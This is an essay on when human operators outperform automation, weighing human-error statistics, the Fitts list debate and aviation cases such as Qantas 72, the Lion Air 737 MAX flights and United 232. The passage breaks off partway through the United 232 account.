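# Where human judgment outperforms automation in systems built to remove people

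## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did. Many designers in aviation, road transport, manufacturing, government offices and business have treated people as the least reliable part of the system, and have expected that removing them would make it safer and cheaper. They are right about much of this work. Where they are wrong, a careful comparison needs to specify which people do better, at what tasks, and compared with what.

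Flying an airliner involves both kinds of work. A computer keeps the aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed more reliably than a pilot does. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) explains that people find it very hard to concentrate on such a task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and that everyone takes about half a second to react to a signal. The computer corrects a deviation in microseconds and does not tire. In January 2009, birds knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York. The captain had to choose between trying for a nearby airport and ditching in the Hudson River, a choice the autopilot had no means of making. He chose the river, and everyone on board survived. Automation did help to carry out his decision. Cummings notes that after a total engine failure, the flight computers of an Airbus A320 trim the aircraft,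 work out the best gliding speed and adjust the pitch for landing.

### Basic terms

An exceptional situation is one that the designers did not foresee or for which the system has no adequate rule, such as losing both engines low over a city. Cummings notes that optimisation algorithms can weigh only the variables chosen at the design stage. Systems that learn from examples are less limited in this way, but they still depend on what their sensors and training data cover. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the household thermostat as a simple example in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. It controls the temperature of a house unaided, but it was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

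A flight crew works under supervisory control for most of a flight, meaning that a machine does the work while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot because it is following a faulty sensor is making an override, a person's decision to reject or change what an automated system has decided or recommended. An override requires some discretion, the authority to depart from a rule or recommendation in a particular case. A benefits officer has discretion if she may accept a late form from a claimant who was in hospital, but not if the software closes the claim and gives her no way to reopen it.

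A correlated failure happens when many machines fail together because they share the same software or face the same event. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten American psychologists on the future of air traffic control, gives an early example. Automatic dial exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, when everybody telephoned at once, and informed people believed that human switchboard operators would have put at least some of the calls through. The psychologists had only opinion to rely on and doubted that the point held for machines in general. They also observed that people vary a great deal under extreme stress, with some collapsing and others working creditably. In a disaster, this variability, which engineers usually count as a defect, may be an advantage because a roomful of operators is unlikely to fail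 all at once.

### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between a person working alone and a machine working alone, for example on how exactly each holds an altitude or how many forms each reads correctly in a day. The machine often does better at routine work, and a designer may conclude that the person has nothing to add.

A machine working alone may do worse than the same machine with a person who can override it. If the machine gets a share *e* of its cases wrong, and the person corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overrides a share *s* of the machine's correct decisions, the error rate changes from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. This is an improvement only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. For example, if the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the person catches half of its errors, the person must wrongly override fewer than about one in 2,000 correct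 decisions to reduce the error rate. If the machine errs once in 100,000 cases, the limit is about one in 200,000.

A person who would do much worse than the machine working alone can therefore still improve the result, provided he intervenes rarely and in the right places. This becomes harder as the machine improves. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed error destroys an aircraft and a needless intervention wastes ten minutes, the pilot is justified in making a great many needless interventions. Cummings reports a favourable case from a search task in which one operator directed several robots. Results were up to 50 percent better when the operator could coach the automation than when it ran alone.

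Measuring whether human judgment outperforms automation requires knowing what would have happened if the person, or the machine, had not acted (the counterfactual). After a successful override, the outcome the machine would have produced is usually missing from the record, and someone has to reconstruct it.

The comparison also depends on whether the person is an average pilot or one of the best trained, and hours in the air don't show which a pilot is. Cummings argues that somebody who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is less of an expert than somebody who has dealt with many failures in the same time. In the same year as the Hudson landing, Air France Flight 447 crashed after its speed sensors iced over and gave false readings, and the crew could not cope with the uncertainty. Anyone who cites the Hudson landing as evidence about pilots in general should also count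 Flight 447.

The claim that human judgment outperforms automation needs different evidence in different settings. For airliners, the practical question is whether to keep pilots who can override the automation, so the evidence has to compare flights with and without such pilots. The comparison has to use ordinary pilots, because passengers get whichever crew is on duty.

A driverless car replaces its driver entirely, so the comparison is between the machine alone and the average driver alone, with drunk and exhausted drivers included in the average. Comparing the car with an alert professional is also useful, but that comparison is about how safe a car could be, not whether this one makes the road safer than it was. If the company also employs people to give remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation from someone outside the driverless vehicle, the car with that help has to be compared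 with the car without it.

In a factory, a manager choosing between a worker and a robot for a single station can compare the two directly. For a whole production line, it is more useful to compare a line that people can stop and correct with one that they can't. In public administration, as with the airliner, the claim is that software plus a caseworker with discretion makes fewer harmful decisions than software alone. The caseworker in that comparison must have a normal caseload. In business, the comparison usually involves a manager who changes an algorithm's forecast. The manager's best argument is private information, which means relevant facts that a person has and the algorithm does not, such as a customer's remark that a large order is about to fall through. But the evidence has to cover all of the manager's changes, including those that made the forecast worse.

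### Fitts's list

Function allocation is deciding which tasks in a system a person does, which a machine does, and which they share. According to *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, two questions come first: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety, and is it achievable? If either answer is no, somebody has to divide the work.

The best-known attempt at a general rule is in the 1951 air-traffic report, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. It lists six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which the machines appeared to surpass people. Machines were ahead at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, at repetitive work, at storing information briefly and then erasing it, at deduction and computation, and at doing many things at once. On response speed, Fitts had figures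 for blindfolded, disoriented pilots. Once they could see again, they took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft by instruments and 1.35 seconds by looking at the ground. An autopilot would have reacted much faster. Machines have kept all five advantages, but people have not kept all six of theirs.

| People ahead in 1951 | Reason or example in the 1951 report | Position in late 2026 |
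|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | The eye picks out a thin black wire against clear sky a quarter of a mile away | Overtaken |
| Perceiving patterns | People recognise their own car in any light, dusty or clean, from any angle | Overtaken on most tasks with good sensors and enough examples |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the kinds of solution that its designer planned | Overtaken in much computer work |
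| Storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part | People recall what they need years after learning it | Overtaken |
| Reasoning inductively | The original idea behind Einstein's theory | Overtaken in much of mathematics and science, where AI now finds new results |
| Exercising judgment | A traffic controller meets an emergency unlike any before and draws on similar ones | Open; it varies with the setting and with what the person knows |

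Opinion had already moved some way towards this a decade ago. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online in 103 countries about the list's eleven entries. The respondents considered machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured beliefs, not machine performance, but experts held similar views. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list "obviously out of date" in several categories and adds that specialists have not agreed on a replacement, perhaps because sensors and computers keep improving. Confident statements about what machines can't do have become outdated in this field. In 2014 Cummings wrote that expert reasoning was beyond computers "for now", and illustrated how far machine learning had to go with an image-recognition program whose 15.8 percent accuracy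 was considered a breakthrough. Fitts was more careful than many of his successors and warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

The loss of those entries matters a great deal where a person alone competes with a machine alone, but less where a person may override the machine, because the value of an override depends on whether the two make mistakes in different cases. A supervisor with weaker judgment than the machine can still catch its error if she can see the cause and the machine can't.

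### The dispute over the list

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this kind of list, whose nickname, MABA-MABA, comes from "men are better at, machines are better at". They object to its assumption that a designer can give a person's task to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics call the substitution myth. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of who does what leaves out the effects that matter.

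For example, a designer gives altitude-keeping to the autopilot because the autopilot is better at it. The pilot then gets less practice at flying by hand, and Fitts himself warned in 1951 that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some manual skill. The designer was counting on that skill for emergencies, so the allocation has altered one of the strengths it was based on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarizes a 1983 observation by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

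In later work with Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household robot. The robot does the chore, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it, which is a different job and calls for different skills. They also compare what designers of automation usually promise, that people will need to know less and make fewer errors, with what tends to happen. People need new knowledge, and they often lack the context to decide well when the machine hands them a problem. New errors also appear where people and machines fail to coordinate.

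The Fitts list still has defenders. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, treat it as a scientific theory about which tasks end up automated, and judge it by the standards for theories, including plausibility, simplicity and fit with the facts. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that a task goes to the machine where the machine surpasses the person, and automating makes no sense where it doesn't. They accept that the list leaves out motivation, learning, cost and much else, but reply that a model that included everything would make no general predictions. They also object that the rival approach, which describes people and machines as a team, gives engineers no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular task and can't be tested. de Winter and Eisma (2025),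 in *Ergonomics and human factors*, repeat that complaint and warn of a style of thinking in which everything relates to everything else. de Winter and Dodou also record that Fitts himself called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

The defence succeeds, but only for a modest claim. If the list accurately describes which tasks designers give to machines, it shows what designers do, and they may have chosen badly. Dekker and Woods are more convincing about what happens to the people who remain than about what to do next. Their substitute question, how to make people and machines "get along together", does not help a designer decide whether a person or a machine should hold the altitude.

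Few experiments have tested Fitts' list itself. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people work with a robot arm to grind simulated damage off a surface. The task required putting the tool in the right place and pressing with the right force. Pressing where there was no damage created new damage. Each participant tried all four ways of dividing these two parts between person and robot. As the list would predict, people did significantly less unwanted grinding when they positioned the tool and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed. They also felt less frustrated and more in control. Participants gave the second-best acceptance rating to the supervisory arrangement, in which the robot did both parts and the person pressed a button when it strayed.

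For a fixed task and a fixed machine, the old division held up. But the experimenters had planted the robot's mistakes at set points, partly to keep the supervisors engaged, whereas real faults occur unpredictably. Each participant also did only five short trials per arrangement, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of skill that takes years to develop, which is the kind of change Dekker and Woods had in mind.

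## How people came to be counted as the weak link

Much of the belief that people are the least reliable part of a system rests on two statistics: that human error plays a part in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and that drivers are responsible for 94 percent of road crashes in the United States. Neither figure shows what would happen if the people were removed, and the agency that published the 94 percent figure warned against reading it as a measure of blame.

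### The 80 percent figure in aviation

An early version of the claim that human error causes most air accidents appears in a Flight Safety Foundation digest (1991), which cites Boeing studies that put human error at as much as 80 percent of the causes of jet losses worldwide. Later writers usually cite Shappell and Weigmann, who devised a system for classifying such errors. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2000) gives a range of 70 to 80 percent for civil and military accidents together. The range is background to their complaint that most accident databases follow no theory of human error and so are hard to use for working out remedies.

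Human error includes more than pilot error. The 1991 digest gives a lower figure, more than 60 percent, for errors by the crews of large jets flying under American airline rules. The classification system covers mistakes at every level, from the cockpit to supervisors and senior managers, according to the University of Illinois. Accidents also tend to have several causes. The NTSB, which investigates American accidents, says in *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) that it cited something the crew did or failed to do in most fatal airline accidents, but as one of many factors. It adds that faults elsewhere in the aviation system may have affected how the crews performed. The figures also depend on which causes the compilers are prepared to record. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) pointed out that 16 years of accident statistics contained no primary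 cause attributed to an airline's management.

The share of accidents attributed to human error can rise without pilots getting worse. According to the 1991 digest, mechanical accidents declined as jets became more reliable, so pilots accounted for a larger share of the accidents that remained. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year, half of them mechanical and half due to pilots. If engineers eliminate 40 of the mechanical ones, the pilots' share rises from 50 to 83 percent, although the pilots are flying exactly as before. If engineers eliminated all 50, the pilots' share would be 100 percent, even though there would be half as many accidents.

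### The 94 percent figure on American roads

The 94 percent figure for road crashes comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page bulletin by Santokh Singh, a statistician working under contract for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It draws on a survey in which researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene between 2005 and 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash the researchers normally recorded one "critical reason", which they assigned to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment, such as an icy road, in 2 percent. In the remaining 2 percent it was unknown.

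The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and is often the last failure in the chain. A delivery driver on an impossible schedule might take a badly banked bend a little too fast on worn tyres and run off the road. The schedule, the bend and the tyres all contributed, but the last failure was the driver's speed, so the crash is counted among the 94 percent attributed to drivers. Since a driver controls the car until the moment of impact, a rule based on the last failure nearly always identifies the driver, just as it would nearly always identify the software if software were driving.

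Singh's bulletin says that nobody should read the critical reason as "the cause of the crash" or as assigning fault, including to drivers. It also explains why the 2 percent figure for vehicles is unreliable. The researchers only looked the vehicles over from the outside, so they mostly recorded visible faults, such as those in tyres and brakes.

These warnings have had little effect, perhaps because the bulletin's opening summary gives the 94 percent figure without them. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) explained the term "critical reason" correctly, but its headline put drivers "at fault in 94% of crashes". A Maine resident sent the NHTSA bulletin to state legislators with a note in which he or she wrote that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and argued that no data show that vehicle inspections make roads safer. The survey behind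 the bulletin is a poor source of such data because it did not properly inspect the vehicles.

### What the accident files leave out

Both statistics are based on accidents. To judge whether people make a system safer, a designer also needs to know how often they prevent accidents, which hardly anybody counts.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, a team plotted the bullet holes in Allied aircraft that had returned from enemy territory, and proposed to add armour where the holes clustered. Wald saw that an aircraft could be hit in these places and still get home. Aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour belonged where there were no holes. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their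 data, because they study the flights that failed and seldom look at the ones that a pilot kept out of trouble.

Whether an aviation incident is reviewed can depend on luck. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) describes a sequence of events that would lead to a review within the industry at one airport. At an airport with a much longer runway, the aircraft might stop well short of the end, and whether anyone noticed might then depend on the air traffic controllers. In a 2013 report, PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, observed that investigators rarely note what pilots do to prevent problems, and that airlines rarely collect data on it.

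Decisions about automation are then based on the accidents people cause, without the ones they prevent. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of Uber, which in 2016 was planning a network of air taxis. Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, and concluded that operators wanting the safest system would favour "the path that realizes full autonomy as quickly as possible". That follows only if pilots cause more accidents than they prevent.

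### Holbrook's calculation

In *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* (2021), Jon Holbrook of NASA tries to fill in the missing half. He combines the 80 percent figure with a PARC/CAST finding that aircraft malfunctions occur on 20 percent of normal flights, and with Boeing's worldwide totals for 2007 to 2016, which were about 244 million departures and 388 accidents. This gives about 310 accidents attributed to human error and about 48.8 million flights that had a malfunction but no accident.

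| | Flights without an accident | Accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to people | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| Not attributed to people | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

By this estimate, pilots successfully manage about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident in which human error plays a part (48.8 million divided by 310). Holbrook had already presented the table two years earlier in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), where he rightly calls it "a thought experiment".

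Some of the ratio's weaknesses matter little. The 20 percent comes from a separate study, in which trained observers sat in on 9,155 ordinary flights at airlines that had arranged the audit. Those airlines may not be typical of the world's, but if the true rate were only 5 percent, the ratio would still be about 39,000. The 310 is also an estimate, since nobody checked which of the 388 accidents involved human error. Holbrook describes all 388 as accidents that destroyed an aircraft or killed someone, but only 166 fit that description in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2017). Most of the others involved serious damage but no deaths. The 2016 list, for example, includes a jet that was waiting to taxi to its gate at Newark when an aircraft under tow hit it. Using the 166 would raise the ratio to about 367,000, so the error understates Holbrook's case.

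The top row of the table is a bigger problem, because it means different things in different columns. It counts errors among the accidents, but among the safe flights it counts malfunctions that pilots dealt with and leaves out the many errors that happened to end well. PARC/CAST reports on unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nearing the runway is too fast, too high or otherwise outside its limits. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go round, but crews did so in only 3 percent of cases. In the other 97 percent they landed safely, though one approach in ten ended with a lapse such as touching down slightly too far along the runway.

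Handling a malfunction does not always mean preventing an accident. PARC/CAST says that most malfunctions do not lead to one. Aircraft have backup systems, and pilots usually follow a checklist written for the problem, which a machine might do equally well. Failures that no checklist covers are rare.

The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. Let *q* be the share of the 48.8 million malfunction flights that would have ended in an accident if a machine had been in charge. The pilots then prevented 48.8 million × *q* accidents. The assumption most favourable to the machine is that it would have avoided all 310 accidents attributed to people and caused none on the remaining flights. In that case, removing the pilots would have made flying safer only if *q* was below 310 divided by 48.8 million, or about one in 157,000. If *q* was one in 10,000, the pilots prevented 4,880 accidents, almost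 16 times the number attributed to people. If *q* was one in a million, they prevented 49, and there would have been about 260 fewer accidents without them.

Nobody has measured *q*. It was surely well above the break-even point for the airliners of those years, because their autopilots were built to hand control back in situations they could not handle. It could be above or below that point for an aircraft designed from the start to fly without a pilot. The calculation also leaves out everything pilots do besides handling malfunctions. According to PARC/CAST, bad weather is a factor on almost 60 percent of normal flights, and only one flight in ten goes as the crew originally programmed it.

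Holbrook's table shows that accident files contain a minute and unrepresentative part of what pilots do, so the 80 percent figure can't settle whether to remove pilots. But the table can't show that pilots save 157,000 flights for each one they lose. Barshi (2025), a NASA colleague, takes the argument too far in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, attributing every accident to human limitations and every safe flight to human capabilities, which gives 628,865 successes per accident. This figure is just the inverse of the accident rate. The same calculation would apply to a fleet with no pilots, since people would have built that fleet too.

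### Studying what goes right

The idea behind these calculations comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who calls the traditional approach Safety-I and his alternative Safety-II. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and people improve it by finding and removing the causes of accidents. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, which means studying how people manage that on an ordinary day. According to *People are the weak link in the system* (Barshi, 2023), Safety-I treats people as a source of error to control and correct, while Safety-II treats them as a source of flexibility, because procedures never cover everything and somebody has to adapt them.

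Ordinary work differs a good deal from the written procedures. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, of which only 12.4 percent kept fully to the heights and tracks of the published arrival route. The same NASA team also developed a way to find successes in flight recordings. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, and used an algorithm to learn the warning signs. They then searched the other half for flights that showed the same signs but did not end up too fast. On one, the pilot had reset the speed in time, and on another, the pilot had slowed the descent. The method is promising because it estimates what would have happened if the pilot had not stepped in, which the table of 244 million flights does not.

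Safety-II has a serious weakness, however, because a good outcome does not prove that the behaviour before it was good. Nearly all the crews who continued their unstabilised approaches landed safely, and a researcher who collects successes could easily count them as examples of skilful adaptation. Holbrook and colleagues admit that they can't tell from the arrival data whether crews left the route to avoid storms or for some worse reason. They also criticise existing lists of pilot behaviour for confusing good actions with good results. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know which actions tend to end in accidents, which they learn by studying accidents.

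The contrast is also overdrawn. Hardly anyone in aviation supposes that procedures are complete and systems are well designed, as believers in Safety-I do on Barshi's chart. PARC/CAST, a conventional official inquiry, devoted pages to failures that no procedure covered. Holbrook and colleagues themselves call the two approaches complementary, and wrote in 2019 that the question of how to turn the theory into practical tools "remains largely open". Since then, Boeing has said in its *2025 Statistical Summary* that it is putting more money into examining flights that went as expected. Proving that this prevents accidents will be slow. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, with one fatal accident in ten million flights, an improvement can take up to six years to show in the statistics.

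### Where the error goes when the operator leaves

An aircraft without a pilot still depends on the people who design it, write its software, maintain it and set the budget for each, and they make mistakes too. Boeing's specialists describe human error in maintenance and air traffic management as a major concern, according to SmartCockpit's *The Role Of Human Factors In Improving Safety*. Removing the pilot therefore removes only part of the 80 percent, and may add to the rest by giving programmers more chances to make mistakes.

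Pilots often catch such mistakes. In 2005 a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let the flight computers use readings from a sensor already known to be faulty, and the manuals gave the crew no specific instructions for the situation. PARC/CAST lists it among the cases in which pilots had to rely on their own knowledge. If the crew had lost control, their handling of the aircraft would have been the last failure in the sequence, and the accident would probably have been counted in the statistics as pilot error.

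A programmer's mistake also spreads differently from a pilot's. Suppose 1,000 aircraft meet the same rare situation. If each has its own pilot, and each pilot independently has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, there will be one crash on average, and probably no more than two. If they all run the same software, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a fatal fault, the average is the same, but most likely no aircraft crash, and there is a small chance of a correlated failure in which all 1,000 do. The fault may also go unnoticed for years, until the situation arises. But an engineer who finds it can correct the whole fleet at once, whereas every pilot has to learn the lesson separately.

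Holbrook and Null (2023) also warn, in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, that a designer who wants to protect a system from its operators may take away the controls or information they would need to step in. The operators then do less harm, but they can no longer correct the designer's mistakes.

### What machines do remove

The errors behind the two statistics are real, and a machine avoids many of them. It does not drink, fall asleep, look at a phone or speed because it is late. In 41 percent of the crashes in which NHTSA assigned the critical reason to the driver, the driver failed to notice something, through inattention, distraction or not looking properly. In 33 percent the driver made a bad decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions, making an illegal manoeuvre or misjudging a gap. Poor handling of the car accounts for 11 percent, and another 7 percent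 are mostly crashes in which the driver fell asleep. Alcohol is not a separate category, presumably because NHTSA counts a drunk driver who misses a red light as one who failed to notice it.

Failures to notice, together with drivers falling asleep or being otherwise incapacitated, account for about 990,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, or 45 percent. A car that constantly monitored the road and always recognised what it detected might avoid most of them. Adding all the bad decisions brings the total to 76 percent, but that overstates what automation could prevent. A machine can easily keep to the speed limit, but like a person, it may misjudge a gap or wrongly predict what another driver will do. It will also have some crashes that a person would avoid. The crash records of driverless taxis are therefore a better guide to the net effect than any breakdown of human crashes.

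In aviation, too, machines have removed some kinds of human error without removing the pilot. PARC/CAST reviewed 26 accidents, chosen because they involved the systems that control an aircraft's path, and found a mistake in manual flying in over 60 percent of them. It also credits automated systems with much of the improvement in safety. One of the clearest gains came from equipment that warns a crew when the aircraft is approaching the ground. Together with better landing procedures, this equipment has greatly reduced crashes in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into a hillside.

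## Pilots and duty officers who prevented disasters

Most disasters that people prevent never appear in accident files, but a few were dramatic enough that investigators reconstructed them second by second. In some, a person noticed that the system was relying on false information, which required evidence from a source other than the failed sensor, such as another instrument, a radar or the view from a window. In others, the crew knew that something had broken but had no procedure for it and had to improvise.

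A designer who wants to remove the person has to replace these two abilities in different ways. An extra sensor and better software for comparing readings may be enough to expose a false one. Handling a failure that the designers ruled out is harder, because they will not have provided for it.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather, with 315 people on board. Three units measured its speed, height and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect that it has.

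After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that one of the units began sending brief false readings at 12.40 pm. The unit's processor was probably labelling one measurement as another, so the computers might receive a height marked as an angle, for instance. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault, which has appeared only three times in 128 million hours of use.

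To guard against false readings, the computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the rest, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false reading but failed if another came 1.2 seconds after the first, when the computers began accepting new values again and treated the false angle as real. Reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had not revealed this gap.

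The autopilot disconnected itself two seconds after the first bad data, and the captain began flying by hand. He heard warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was going too fast. The speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. Unsure of his own display, he flew by the others.

At 12.42 the computers pitched the nose down by as much as 8.4 degrees. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It dropped 690 feet in all, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the computers pitched the nose down again, less violently. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

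By now the warnings were arriving faster than the crew could clear them. The captain told everyone to stay strapped in. He switched off the automatic thrust in case the false data affected the engines, and flew to Learmonth on the standby instruments. The aircraft landed there 47 minutes after the second drop.

The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the software flaw could have caused anything worse than it did, so the crew probably did not save the airliner from its own computers. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, and the captain did not foresee it and could not override it during that time. But the crew kept the aircraft safely in the air after its autopilot had disconnected and one set of instruments had become useless, and they got the injured to medical help quickly.

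The captain had found the false readings by comparing them with good ones. The computers had also been receiving good readings throughout from the other two units, and lacked only a sound rule for using them. Airbus has since added one, and ATSB (2011) reports that the new software is immune to false data from any single unit. For this fault, better software can do what the captain did.

### A false missile alarm

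Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived.

The alarm certainly happened. Yury Votintsev, the general in charge of Soviet missile defence at the time, described it in his memoirs in the 1990s, and the accepted explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. But the account of Petrov's reasoning is his own. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had a funny feeling in his gut, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing, though real missiles would have needed several more minutes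 to come within its range. His point about the number of missiles was a judgement about how American commanders would behave.

The record does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though many people credit him with it. He could not launch anything himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that a launch would have required confirmation from several independent systems, though Russia had an obvious interest in saying so. But relations with Washington were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Nobody knows what the leadership would have done with a warning that the duty officer had endorsed, so the size of the risk he removed is unknown.

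### Two flights of one 737 MAX

In October 2018, two crews from the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew the same Boeing 737 MAX with the same faulty sensor on consecutive flights. The first crew landed safely, but on the second flight the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS. It pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported too large an angle of attack. It did this by adjusting the trim, which on a 737 means tilting the small horizontal wing at the tail. The plane had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On 28 October, before a flight from Bali to Jakarta, mechanics fitted a replacement left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high.

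Indonesia's accident investigators described both flights in their 2019 final report. As the aircraft left the runway in Bali, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. He compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, decided that his own was wrong, and handed control to the first officer, whose display was right. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming the nose down, and the first officer found the controls getting heavier. The captain then used two switches to cut power to the trim motor. When he restored the power, the problem returned, so he cut it again for the rest of the flight, and the first officer adjusted the trim with a hand wheel.

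The next morning a different captain faced the same warnings and the same nose-down trim. He countered the trim more than 20 times with the switch on his control column, but each time MCAS started again. Meanwhile the first officer looked for the right checklist. After several minutes the captain handed over control without explaining how much he had been correcting. The first officer's corrections were too brief, neither pilot used the cut-out switches, and the aircraft dived.

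Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, and both had the switches within reach. But the first captain had learned before take-off that mechanics had replaced the sensor, and he identified early which instruments were working. He also gave the controls to his colleague, which left him free to think. An off-duty pilot was sitting in the cockpit too, and Bloomberg reported in 2019, citing people familiar with the investigation, that this pilot worked out what was wrong. The second captain was fully occupied with holding the nose up. His first officer, whose training records showed earlier difficulties, was slow to find a procedure he should have known by heart.

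The second crew also lacked information that might have saved their flight. After landing in Jakarta, the captain who had saved the first flight reported disagreements in the speed and altitude readings. He did not mention the shaking control column, the runaway trim, or that he had cut power to the trim. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft.

Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about three seconds, but the crew that succeeded took more than three minutes. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew, flying another MAX with a false reading, correctly identified the fault and did cut the power to the trim, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the hand wheel. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

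### Skill, rules and knowledge

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels, which help to explain why some of these tasks are much harder than others. At the skill level, a person acts from long practice with hardly any conscious thought, as a pilot does when holding an aircraft straight on a clear day. At the rule level, she recognises a known problem and applies a stored "if this, then that" answer, such as the checklist for an engine failure. At the knowledge level, she has no stored answer, so she has to set a goal, reason from what she knows about the system, and try out possible solutions in her head or on the real aircraft.

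The first Lion Air crew were working mostly at the rule level. Boeing had a checklist for a trim motor that would not stop, which included using the cut-out switches, but the crew had difficulty recognizing that this was their problem.

Nadine Sarter and two colleagues at the University of Michigan used these levels in a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023). They argue that pilots matter more at each step from skill to rules to knowledge. Automation is already good at work that needs only skill. They see the rule level as the best place for pilots and machines to share tasks, and expect the knowledge level to remain with pilots for the foreseeable future.

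Part of their case for that forecast is now as outdated as Cummings's 2014 remarks on expert reasoning, because it relies on a 2021 article that said AI lacks common sense and can't reason about causes. But before a system that reasons well in general can take over from a crew, it still has to work in a damaged aircraft, with partial information and within minutes. Their accident cases show what that involves.

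### United flight 232

On 19 July 1989 a DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when the fan in its tail engine broke apart. The pieces disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could not move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all considered such a failure so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it.

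The aircraft began a descending right turn, even though the first officer had turned his control wheel fully left and pulled it fully back. The captain, Alfred Haynes, saw that the aircraft was about to roll over and closed the left engine's throttle. The greater thrust on the right swung the nose left and raised the right wing, and the aircraft levelled. The crew had found that they could steer with the two remaining engines.

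The crew also had to control the aircraft's height. An aircraft whose pilots can't move the elevators tends to rise and fall in long waves. When the nose drops, the aircraft speeds up, which increases lift and raises the nose. The aircraft then slows, and the nose drops again. The crew damped the waves by adding power as the nose went down and reducing it as the nose came up. They had to learn by feel how much power to use and when. They also radioed United's maintenance engineers, who had nothing to suggest.

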